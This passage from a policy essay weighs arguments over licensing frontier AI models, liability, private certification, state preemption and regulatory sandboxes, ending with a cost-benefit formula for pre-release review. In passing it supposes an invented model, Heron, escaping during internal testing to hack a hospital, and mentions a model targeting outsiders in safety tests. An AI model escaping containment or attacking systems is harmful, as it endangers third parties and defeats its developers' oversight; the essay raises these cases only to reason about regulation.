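Most current American laws and proposals avoid this by exempting small companies. California, New York and the draft Great American AI Act reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same $10 million would be at most 2% of revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires outside verification only above $5 billion. These thresholds address the complaint about direct costs, but they don't help a start-up that has to wait for the review of the large company's model it builds on, or a small lab whose customers come to prefer government-reviewed models.

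A revenue threshold also misses dangerous models built by companies with little revenue. Few such companies can build them while frontier training costs so much, but more will be able to as training gets cheaper. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, covers more companies each year, including small ones that can't afford to comply, as Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, would regulate the leading companies rather than individual models.

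### Officials and invisible harms

Agency officials face hearings and headlines if they approve a product that kills people, but hardly anyone traces deaths to a slow approval. Out of Control calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and gives the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that reached Americans years after Europeans. On this view, even honest, competent officials will refuse too much, because only a bad approval can end their careers.

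A regulator does have an incentive to be too cautious, but a developer left to decide for itself has the opposite bias, because it profits from every release. A patient may never hear of a drug that is stuck in review, whereas a frontier developer and its largest customers would complain loudly about a delayed model. Such pressure can change an agency. More than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency later created faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

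A legislature can also design the approval process to offset excessive caution. OpenAI's plan lets a company release its model if the testers miss their deadline, and the FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider a model's benefits. The argument is much weaker against a process with rules like these, but it is still a good reason to oppose one that has no deadline or ignores what users lose by waiting.

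### Standards written too early

A regulator has to decide what counts as safe, and nobody yet knows how to certify that a model is. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, recommends waiting for industry standards to emerge from experience, "shaped by practitioners rather than regulators". Ball gives compute thresholds as an example of what can go wrong. Legislators wrote several of them when developers improved models mainly by enlarging the initial training run. Developers then found that further training in step-by-step reasoning could produce a frontier model with less computing power, and many of the thresholds would have missed such a model.

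People who study the FDA share some of these doubts. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that a simple version of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because some of the risks are too uncertain to assign probabilities to. A bad rule may also stay in force. An essay in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, warns that state laws passed as "experiments" tend to become permanent unless they include an expiry date.

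This is a strong argument against putting technical details in a statute, and the FRONTIER Act's one-way compute threshold already has this problem. The argument is much weaker against an agency, which can revise its rules without waiting for Congress. ARI's scheme has an expiry date, and California's S.B. 53 sets few technical standards.

AEI's alternative also works better for some harms than for others. Insecure code and chatbot fraud happen often enough for companies to learn from them, but a standard for preventing engineered pandemics has to be set before several have happened.

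### Competition with China

David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026, warned in June that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Castro adds that foreign developers will keep publishing open-weight models. An American rule would then burden American companies while similar capabilities remained available for anyone to download.

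How much a review would shorten the lead depends on when it happens. A 30-day check before release delays sales by a month, but the developer can keep training its next model. The delays would add up if a company needed permission before using each model internally, because AI does a growing share of the work of building its successor. Sacks's argument is therefore strongest against approval before internal use, which is also when a regulator could best catch a dangerous model early.

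Chinese companies face limits too, since officials test public AI services before launch, mostly for forbidden content. If the American lead is six to nine months, Castro's point about open models depends partly on timing, because holding back a model that is good at hacking could give defenders several months to repair software before a similar model appears abroad.

Competition with China is a convincing reason to reject reviews that last years, but it doesn't justify skipping a month of testing, especially since an American model could cause an accident in the United States whatever China does.

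### Existing agencies, courts and liability

Many harms from AI are already illegal. Prosecutors can charge a hacker who uses a model, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that lies about one, and the FDA reviews software that diagnoses disease. In an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute describes the American approach to computing as "much more ex-post and responsive in character".

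Sacks would rely mainly on lawsuits. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down if they wanted to, but should stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

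Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* accuses AI companies of telling legislators that ordinary law is enough, then telling courts that it doesn't apply to them. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that product liability law doesn't cover chatbots because they are services, and that developers owe no duty of care to people who use a chatbot for therapy.

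Legislators could settle that question. From 9 December 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, so a claimant has to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the company was careless. Sacks can fairly cite this rule as a model for his approach, though the EU has it alongside the AI Act's powers to inspect and recall.

Clearer law wouldn't solve the problem of a company that can't pay. Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance to 1 in 2,000.

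Damage avoided: 0.0005 × $1 trillion = $500 million a year

Payments avoided: 0.0005 × $20 billion = $10 million a year

The safeguard saves the public five times what it costs, but a company that thought only about lawsuits would lose $90 million a year by buying it. Suppose instead that the danger is a 1 in 20 chance each year of a $10 billion accident, which the company could pay for. Halving that chance saves the company $250 million a year, so it buys the safeguard without a regulator telling it to.

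Compulsory insurance would help if the premium reflected the risk. In the trillion-dollar case, though, the safeguard would be worth buying only if the company could pay at least $200 billion, which would require about $180 billion of cover. The compulsory scheme for the entire US nuclear power industry provides roughly $16 billion. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI also warn that insurance can complement clear liability rules but not replace them (LawAI, 2025). If courts rarely hold developers responsible, insurers have little to charge for.

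Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024) suggests a cleverer remedy. Courts could add punitive damages to the award for a smaller accident if the same conduct might have caused a catastrophe that nobody could pay for. In the example, the company could not pay $980 billion of the damage. If smaller accidents were 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, courts could recover that amount by adding $9.8 billion to each award, which the company could pay. If they were only ten times as likely, courts would have to add $98 billion, which would again bankrupt the company. The remedy therefore works only if smaller accidents are much more likely than the catastrophe.

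Liability gives small companies the weakest incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because they have the least to lose, yet opponents want to protect these companies from regulation. The argument that existing law is enough is strong for ordinary accidents and fraud, provided that courts accept the claims, but it fails for the catastrophes that the proposed regulators are mainly meant to prevent.

### Political control of AI companies

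An agency that can refuse permission has leverage over any company that displeases the president. Castro asks readers to imagine Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon if the government could also have held up every commercial release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, points to China, where the algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after launch. Officials then started withholding registration until they were satisfied with a model's politics, which turned the registry into a licensing system.

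Out of Control also raises a constitutional objection. Requiring a licence for a tool that writes text looks like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, which American courts almost never allow. The outcome of a court challenge is hard to predict. Since the encryption cases of the 1990s, courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, but they let the government regulate what code does more freely than what it expresses. Requiring tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens would therefore be much easier to defend than requiring tests of its political views.

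The usual reply is that a president already has this leverage, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval, but in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) he calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than a formal one, which would at least provide public reasons and a right of appeal. He wants Congress to write clear limits that cover only significant risks. The Center for American Progress, on the left, reaches a similar diagnosis in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

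A statute would not remove the danger, however. A president willing to misuse export controls might also misuse licensing, and would have a chance to do so at every model release. This is the opponents' most persuasive argument, because good testing and adequate funding would not prevent such misuse. Legislators who want a power to block models should limit it to named dangers, require written reasons, provide quick access to a judge, and close off the informal routes that officials used in 2026.

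### What opponents would do instead

Few of these critics want the government to do nothing. Castro would give CAISI more money to test models and put much more effort into fixing insecure software, which criminals were exploiting long before frontier AI existed. Out of Control supports voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for cyber defenders.

This testing would be a cheap way to find problems, but the developer could ignore the findings. It would also need far more money than CAISI has. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a case for compulsory vetting from the centrist think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer's salary is about $1 million, so the whole budget would pay for about 15 engineers and leave nothing for computing.

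Ball, who has the most developed alternative, thinks a central agency would attract lobbying from far more than the AI industry, since lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose income to AI. Any of them might ask the agency to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's work. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good agency. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has bipartisan support but is underfunded and uses outdated computers.

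Unlike Sacks, Ball distrusts lawsuits too. He expects judges and juries with no expertise to write the standards case by case, and lawyers to sue the richest defendant rather than the most responsible one. Only about half of what defendants pay in such cases reaches the victims. He objects most to holding developers responsible for their customers' misuse. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and he thinks AI will become just as basic to everything people do.

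His scheme would replace this part of liability with private certification:

1. A legislature sets up a commission of agency heads and appointed experts. The commission licenses private certifiers that have technical skill and are independent of the industry, preferably several of them.
2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer may choose a certifier or stay out of the scheme.
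3. The certifier audits its developers once a year.
4. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for harm that a user caused by misusing its model.
5. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission audits the certifiers and can revoke the licence of a negligent one. Every developer that it certified then loses protection.

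Suppose a criminal uses Heron, the invented model from the licensing example, to hack into a hospital's computers. If Heron's developer has a certificate, the hospital can sue the criminal but not the developer. If Heron itself escapes during an internal test and hacks into the hospital's computers, the hospital can still sue the developer. Claims under statutes such as consumer protection law would also remain available.

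Ball's collective penalty in the last step is meant to keep developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier. A careful company has a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because it could lose its own protection if another client causes a disaster. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so one certifier might end up with most of them. The commission could then punish that certifier only by exposing much of the industry to lawsuits, and it might well decide not to.

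Protection from lawsuits gives developers little reason to join if they expect to win in court or would go bankrupt in a catastrophe anyway. Ball suggests that legislators could limit full protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. For larger harms, the law would only presume that a certified developer took reasonable care. This would be fairer to victims of large disasters but would make joining less attractive.

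Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They also want licensed private regulators to compete for business, but every company the law covers would have to choose one. Government would set the results the regulators must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and let them choose the methods. Compulsory membership solves the problem of companies staying out. Setting results is difficult for catastrophes, because an accident rate of zero could be due to excellent regulation or good luck.

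State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's S.B. 813 in 2025 to put private certification into law. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, supported it. An early version had the state attorney general choose the private certifying bodies and gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill has not become law.

| Scheme | Must developers join? | Who authorises the private bodies? | What does a certified developer gain? |
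|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Government, which also sets the results required | Permission to operate |
| Ball | No | A commission | Protection from tort claims over users' misuse |
| S.B. 813, early version | No | The attorney general | A defence to claims for injury or property damage |

Competition might produce better tests than a single agency would, and it would spread political power more widely. Ball's version still gives up a lot of control, because nobody could stop an uncertified developer from releasing a model. Hadfield and Clark's design is better for catastrophic risks, but it makes regulation compulsory, so it loses much of its appeal to people who oppose a new regulator.

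### One federal rule or many state laws

Opponents of a new regulator usually also want Congress to preempt state AI laws. Companies already have to follow more than 20 different state privacy laws, and *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), an essay on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that such patchworks hurt small firms most. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) says any federal AI framework must be a single, preemptive law for the same reason. One large state's rule can also in effect bind the whole country, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere.

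The White House's March 2026 framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave in place general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. Just Security objects that this test would weigh a law's burden on AI companies without considering what the law achieves. States could keep their old liability rules but not adapt them to AI.

The framework would also stop states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law using their models. That undermines Sacks's case for liability, because tort law is mostly state law and misuse by customers is among the main dangers of a frontier model. Ball would at least require developers to pass audits in exchange for protection.

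Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to preempt the states through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The opposition comes from both parties. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) quotes Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as saying that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", though she has since drafted her own preemption bill. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

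As a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act limited its three-year override to state laws on how companies develop AI, leaving states free to regulate how AI is used. That line is hard to draw. If a state required companies to check their training data for bias before selling a model, a court could treat the requirement as a rule about either development or use.

The administration has also gone to court over Colorado's law on "high-risk" AI systems. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. The state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and legislators moved to replace the law with a narrower one.

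The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is not yet very burdensome. A developer can usually comply with both California's and New York's laws by meeting the stricter deadline. The case for preemption would be much stronger if states began to approve models, because one state might reject a model that another had approved. It is also stronger for laws on the use of AI, which affect thousands of ordinary businesses.

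A single federal safety standard would still be better than several state ones, provided that it is in place before Congress removes the state standards. The March framework includes no safety testing for frontier models, so adopting it would remove the only binding American rules on catastrophic risk without replacing them. Adoption is less likely after the midterms because Democrats will control both chambers from January, though Smith does not expect the patchwork of state rules to end.

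## The case for regulatory sandboxes

Many people on both sides of the debate over a new regulator admit that nobody yet knows exactly what good AI safety rules would require. Supporters of regulatory sandboxes think officials could find out by watching firms test products on a limited number of real customers before deciding which rules those products need.

### How a sandbox works

The idea comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's lenders, insurers and financial advisers. Start-ups needed authorisation before they could serve customers, but investors often wanted to see customers before they would fund the work of getting authorised. The FCA published a plan for a sandbox in November 2015 and opened it in June 2016, accepting 24 of the first 69 applicants. By late 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries and territories.

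Suppose a start-up called Larch has built an AI adviser that tells people in debt which bills to pay first. Debt advice needs FCA authorisation, and Larch can't afford to meet every requirement before it knows whether the product works. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the FCA's scheme.

When Larch applies, the FCA checks whether its product falls within British financial services, is genuinely new, is likely to benefit customers and is ready to test. Larch must also show that it needs the sandbox. If it could easily get ordinary authorisation, the FCA would tell it to seek that instead.

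The two sides then agree on limits. Larch gets a restricted authorisation to advise 500 people for six months. It has to tell them they are part of a trial, and a human adviser checks every recommendation for the first month. If the worst likely mistake would cost a customer £400 in fees, Larch could owe at most £200,000, so it shows it has that much set aside. Customers can still take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

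Larch reports errors and complaints every week. In the second month, the reports show that the software treats unpaid council tax like credit card debt, although the penalties for not paying council tax are much harsher. Larch stops advising on council tax until it fixes the problem. The FCA now knows to check for the same mistake at other firms.

At the end of the trial, Larch submits a final report. If the results are good, it asks the FCA to lift the restrictions and must then follow all the ordinary rules. If they are bad, it closes the service, compensates anyone it has harmed and finds its remaining customers another adviser.

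Larch never had permission to break a rule. The FCA can waive or modify some of its own rules for a trial, but it cannot waive an Act of Parliament, and much of what it offers is advice and a limited licence. Other sandboxes exist mainly to grant waivers. A waiver might let Larch skip checking whether a customer can afford a repayment plan. People who argue about sandboxes often mean different schemes, and most objections are to waivers.

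### The EU: supervision with the law in force

The EU's AI Act mostly provides supervised testing. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as amended, requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, either its own or one shared with other states. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved that deadline from 2 August 2026 and also postponed the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have only four months to test such systems before the duties apply.

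A company and the national authority agree a plan, which can include trials in real-world conditions. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. The protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the officials responsible for them actively supervised the trial and gave guidance on compliance. The company remains liable for any damage it does to others. The authority can suspend or end the trial if nothing can adequately reduce a serious risk.

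After the trial, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act. The report stays confidential unless both sides agree to publish it, so other companies may learn little from a failed trial. However, each authority must publish an annual summary of its results.

Article 58 requires the Commission to write common rules for applying to sandboxes and lets small firms take part free of charge in most cases. The law firm CMS reports that the Commission has published a draft of these rules. Article 59 comes closest to a waiver because it lets a company develop AI in areas of public interest, such as health or transport, using personal data collected for another purpose. The company must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not work, keep the personal data in an isolated system and delete it when the trial ends.

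### Utah, Texas and Britain

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can sign an agreement with a company that lowers its fines or gives it time to correct a violation before the state punishes it. Each agreement sets limits on users, lasts up to 12 months, and can be extended once for the same length. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, the company Doctronic can use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

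The Texas scheme took effect in January 2026. With approval from the state's Department of Information Resources, a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a licence that state law normally requires. State officials cannot punish the company for breaking a law they have waived. The company must report every quarter, and it cannot get a waiver from the Texas AI law's own bans, such as the one on systems designed to encourage suicide.

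Britain's government proposed an AI Growth Lab in October 2025. The lab would suspend or modify particular legal requirements for supervised trials in areas such as health care, transport and professional services, and successful changes could become permanent. The government asked whether it should run the lab itself or leave that to existing regulators. It also proposed barring the lab from changing some protections, including workers' rights and consumer safeguards. Because regulators cannot waive an Act of Parliament, the plan needs new legislation.

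### Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz introduced a much broader waiver scheme in September 2025. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would put the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in charge. A company would list the federal rules it wanted waived, and OSTP would have 14 days to send the request to every agency that enforces one of them.

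Each agency would have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP would presume that the agency had no objection, and OSTP could go ahead. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule the agency within 60 days.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times. At ten years in total, it could outlast the product it was meant to test. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach.

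The company would sign an agreement on how to reduce the risks, warn its customers and report any harm within 72 hours. Customers would keep any existing right to sue for their actual losses. But the bill sets no limit on how many customers a trial can have, and it does not require the company to set money aside for compensation.

OSTP could also propose a waiver without a company's request, and any company could apply to use it once the agency or the director had approved it. Every year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and the House would have to consider the resulting resolution on a fast timetable. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker (*SANDBOX Act*, 2025).

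### The sandboxes in the CLARITY Act

Another proposal reached the Senate floor as part of a cryptocurrency bill. The July text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), usually called the CLARITY Act, would have the Federal Reserve and five other financial regulators each set up an AI innovation lab. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) notes that the labs were new to the bill.

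Under the bill, a bank could ask its regulator to waive or modify a regulation by proposing another way to comply. The bank would have to show that its plan was more likely than not to meet the bill's standards, which include serving the public or customers in some way and posing no risk to the financial system or national security. The regulator would have 120 days to decide and could extend that by another 120. If it still hadn't decided, the application would be approved automatically.

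During the trial, the regulator could enforce only the agreed substitute in place of the waived regulation. It could still act against fraud, market manipulation and unsafe practices, and could ask a court to stop a trial that put consumers in immediate danger. Each trial would last at least a year, and the bill sets no maximum.

The same bill has a second sandbox that is much more like the FCA's, run by the two agencies that oversee securities and futures markets. A firm could have no more than 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue, and could raise no more than $20 million from customers and investors. It would have to say at the start how it planned to leave the sandbox, for example by registering as an ordinary firm, and would have to publish its progress twice a year. If an agency failed to decide on an application within 180 business days, it would apparently have to let the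 firm begin.

On 15 September the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up the CLARITY Act, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Taking it up required 60 votes. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was still pressing for the bill in November.

| Scheme | Status, December 2026 | Who decides | What the firm gets | Longest trial |
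|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Open since 2016 | FCA | Restricted authorisation, advice, some waivers | Agreed for each trial |
| EU AI Act | Due by August 2027 | National authorities | Advice and protection from fines | Agreed for each trial |
| Utah | Open since 2024 | State AI office | Lower fines or time to correct violations | 24 months |
| Texas | In force since January 2026 | Department of Information Resources | Waiver of state laws | 36 months, with possible extension |
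| AI Growth Lab (UK) | Proposed in 2025 | Government or existing regulators | Waiver of particular legal requirements | Not settled |
| SANDBOX Act | Not passed | Agencies, then OSTP on appeal | Waiver of federal rules | 10 years |
| CLARITY Act, AI labs | Blocked in the Senate | Six financial regulators | A substitute for a regulation | No maximum |
| CLARITY Act, small firms | Blocked in the Senate | Securities and futures regulators | Exemption from parts of securities or futures law | 3 years |

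### Learning from small failures

Many rules assume that a person does the work. If the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription renewal, testing whether software makes fewer mistakes would be illegal. Cruz says a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*).

Sandboxes would also benefit regulators. Larch's mistake about council tax affected a few dozen people at most, and the FCA heard about it within weeks. Without a trial, officials would have had to predict the problem or wait until thousands of people had followed bad advice. The law firm Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework* (2025) describes the reports to Congress under Cruz's bill as a way to inform later AI policy. If several firms operate safely for two years without following a rule, that is some evidence that the rule is unnecessary.

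A successful sandbox trial is weaker evidence against a rule than it looks. Firms that volunteer are probably more careful than average, and they know that officials are watching. A rule that they can safely ignore might still be needed for everyone else.

Some supporters of sandboxes dislike Cruz's version. *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), by the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which favours lower taxes and lighter regulation, argues that the United States needs better-designed AI sandboxes.

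### The dispute over waivers

The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner, calls Cruz's bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". Cruz replies that a waiver is not a free pass and that conduct that is illegal without AI would stay illegal with it (IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*).

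The bill's text mostly supports the critics' claim that it is broad. It covers any product or production method that uses AI even in part, so a steelworks that controls its furnaces with AI could ask for a waiver from pollution limits. The bill allows waivers only of agency rules, not statutes, but Congress often leaves agencies to set the actual limits. Cruz's reply is right about crimes that the waiver doesn't name, but a waiver exists to allow something that a rule forbids. The law firm Steptoe, which sees promise in the scheme, also reads it broadly. Its *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* suggests that companies could seek relief from rules on consumer protection, health privacy, employment and the export of AI technology.

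Critics also worry about who would get the waivers. James Goodwin, policy director at the Center for Progressive Reform, argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* (2025) that exempting companies one at a time lets a president hand out political favours. He doesn't think the bill is unprecedented, because the Trump administration was already granting such exemptions. In 2025, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency set up an email address where companies could ask for presidential exemptions from air pollution rules.

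Lawfare points out that OSTP would have the final say and that temporary waivers might become permanent. A letter published by the Writers Guild of America objects that agencies would not have to consult the people a trial might harm. Supporters can reply that OSTP would have to publish its criteria, that Congress would get a list of the companies with waivers, and that courts could review decisions. These checks are useful, but most would come after the waiver had taken effect. The FCA avoids much of the problem because it knows the rules and decides on the trials itself, and no White House office can overrule it.

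In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), 78 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumer Reports, opposed the CLARITY Act's labs, telling Senate leaders that financial firms already use AI within the law and don't need exemptions. They fear discrimination in lending, abusive debt collection and wrongly frozen accounts, and say that people harmed in a trial would have "little to no path for redress". PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that the letter, sent on 3 August, doesn't reject AI in finance outright.

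The letter overstates what the labs could do. It says firms could escape civil rights and consumer protection laws, but the bill lets the labs waive only regulations, so statutes such as the federal ban on discrimination in lending would still apply. Regulators would also oversee the trials by enforcing the substitute rules. The groups make a stronger point about redress, because a customer may have nothing to sue over if the regulator has waived the rule that a bank would otherwise have broken.

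The small-firm sandbox would override state registration and licensing laws for securities and futures, but not state laws on fraud and general consumer protection. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) is therefore only partly right to call the sandbox provision another attempt to preempt state AI laws.

Automatic approval seems the worst feature of the labs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would run one of them, and the administration has tried since 2025 to cut most of the bureau's staff. An agency in that condition could approve a risky trial because no one had read the application.

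Legislators could fix most of these problems by ending automatic approval, capping the number of customers, requiring firms to have money for compensation and leaving the final decision with the agency that wrote the rule. The critics' case is therefore strong against the SANDBOX Act and weaker against the CLARITY Act's small-firm scheme, and it has little force against a sandbox like the FCA's.

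### Would a sandbox work for frontier models?

Larch's trial was safe because its product did one job. The FCA could work out the worst likely loss for one customer, multiply it by 500 and check that Larch could pay. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented frontier model from earlier sections, gives 500 people access for six months. Any one of them might use it to attack a hospital's computers or get help making a pathogen. The damage would depend little on the number of customers, and the developer might not be able to pay for it.

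A small trial would also miss rare failures. If each of the 500 people had 20 conversations with Heron, officials would see the results of 10,000. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in the trial. If Heron then went on sale and handled ten million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day.

A sandbox trial might harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as the people Mythos 5 targeted in the British AI Security Institute's July tests.

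Waivers make even less sense for frontier models, at least in the United States, because there are few binding rules to waive. Exempting a developer from California's S.B. 53 would mostly free it from having to publish its safety framework and report incidents, but a sandbox is supposed to produce that kind of information.

Cruz's bill could also weaken a future frontier regulator. The bill covers rules that a statute requires an agency to write, so a developer could ask OSTP to waive the regulator's safety rules unless Congress excluded them. It defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely" to cause injury or death, so a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills thousands might not count.

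Sandboxes suit products built on frontier models much better. A trial of Heron for renewing prescriptions in ten clinics would have a clear purpose, known patients, and doctors who could catch mistakes. The closest thing in law to a frontier sandbox also covers products. The amended Article 57 allows the EU's AI Office to set up a sandbox for the AI systems it supervises directly, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a frontier developer's chatbot. CMS described a plan to open it in 2028, though Article 57 gives no date and leaves the decision to the office. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority. The sandbox would cover the chatbot, but the model would remain subject to the separate duties for general-purpose models.

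The American government improvised something like a frontier sandbox in 2026, when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. Like a sandbox, the arrangement was temporary and limited who could use the model. But it had no published entry test, no agreed standard for leaving and no duty to tell the public what officials learned.

A proper frontier sandbox would need all of these and several things that the FCA's lacks. Tests for the most dangerous abilities should come first, so that nobody discovers during a customer trial that a model can help make a pathogen. The developer would then admit users it had vetted, such as hospitals and security firms, instead of the first 500 to sign up. It would keep the weights on its own secure servers, record how people used the model and be able to cut off access immediately.

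The trial could expand in stages. Heron might spend its first month without internet access, get limited access in the second, and go on sale only after hired attackers had failed to get past its filters for 30 days. If the regulator fell behind, the model would stay at its current stage. Taking part would have to be compulsory, since a developer could otherwise leave after a bad result and sell the model anyway.

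That would amount to approval before release in several steps, so it would not satisfy people who support sandboxes as an alternative to licensing. It might still be better than a single decision on launch day, because officials would see how the model behaved with real users before millions of people had it. But like any check at release, it would miss the developer's earlier internal use of Heron unless the trial began when that use did.

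## Does approval before release cost more than it saves?

Any check before release, even a staged one, keeps a model from people who would have used it. Requiring approval makes sense only if the check removes enough danger to justify that loss. A short formula gives the minimum reduction in danger that someone would have to believe in to favor approval.

### The break-even point

A review pays for itself when:

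fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of delay + cost of compliance

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year to its users and developer together, and a review delays its release by 30 days. Suppose also that the disaster the review might prevent would do $1 trillion of damage.

Cost of delay: $10 billion × 30/365 = $0.82 billion

Fall in probability needed: $0.82 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.082 percentage points

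The review therefore has to prevent about one such disaster for every 1,200 models it examines. Adding $20 million for compliance barely changes the result. If the review takes 12 months, the delay costs $10 billion, and the review has to prevent one disaster for every 100 models.

| Size of the harm | Fall needed, 30-day delay | Fall needed, 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.08 percentage points | 1 point |
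| $100 billion | 0.8 points | 10 points |
| $10 billion | 8 points | 100 points |
| $1 billion | 82 points | Impossible |

California's law counts $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe. On these assumptions, delaying every frontier model by a month to prevent harms of that size would cost far more than it saves, so approval before release makes sense only for preventing much larger disasters.

A review also can't lower the probability of a disaster by more than the starting risk. If a review catches half of the models that would have caused a disaster, the 30-day version is worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 1 in 600.

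False alarms add to the cost. If testers wrongly hold back one safe model in 20 for another six months, the average cost is $0.25 billion per model, which adds almost a third to the cost of the 30-day review.

Nobody knows most of these inputs. No AI model has caused a trillion-dollar disaster, so there is no record from which to calculate the probability, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. How far a review would lower the risk depends on whether tests can detect the danger, which is a separate dispute. The $10 billion is uncertain too. Customers still have the previous model during the review, so they lose only the improvement. But if the new model would have helped defenders repair software, the delay also reduces safety.

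If an equally capable model is already on sale, holding back a second one removes little danger, but the public also loses little because customers can use the first.

The formula counts a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. People who buy insurance evidently disagree, and anyone who shares their caution should accept a review even if it reduces the probability of the loss by somewhat less than the formula requires.

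### How the FDA approves a drug

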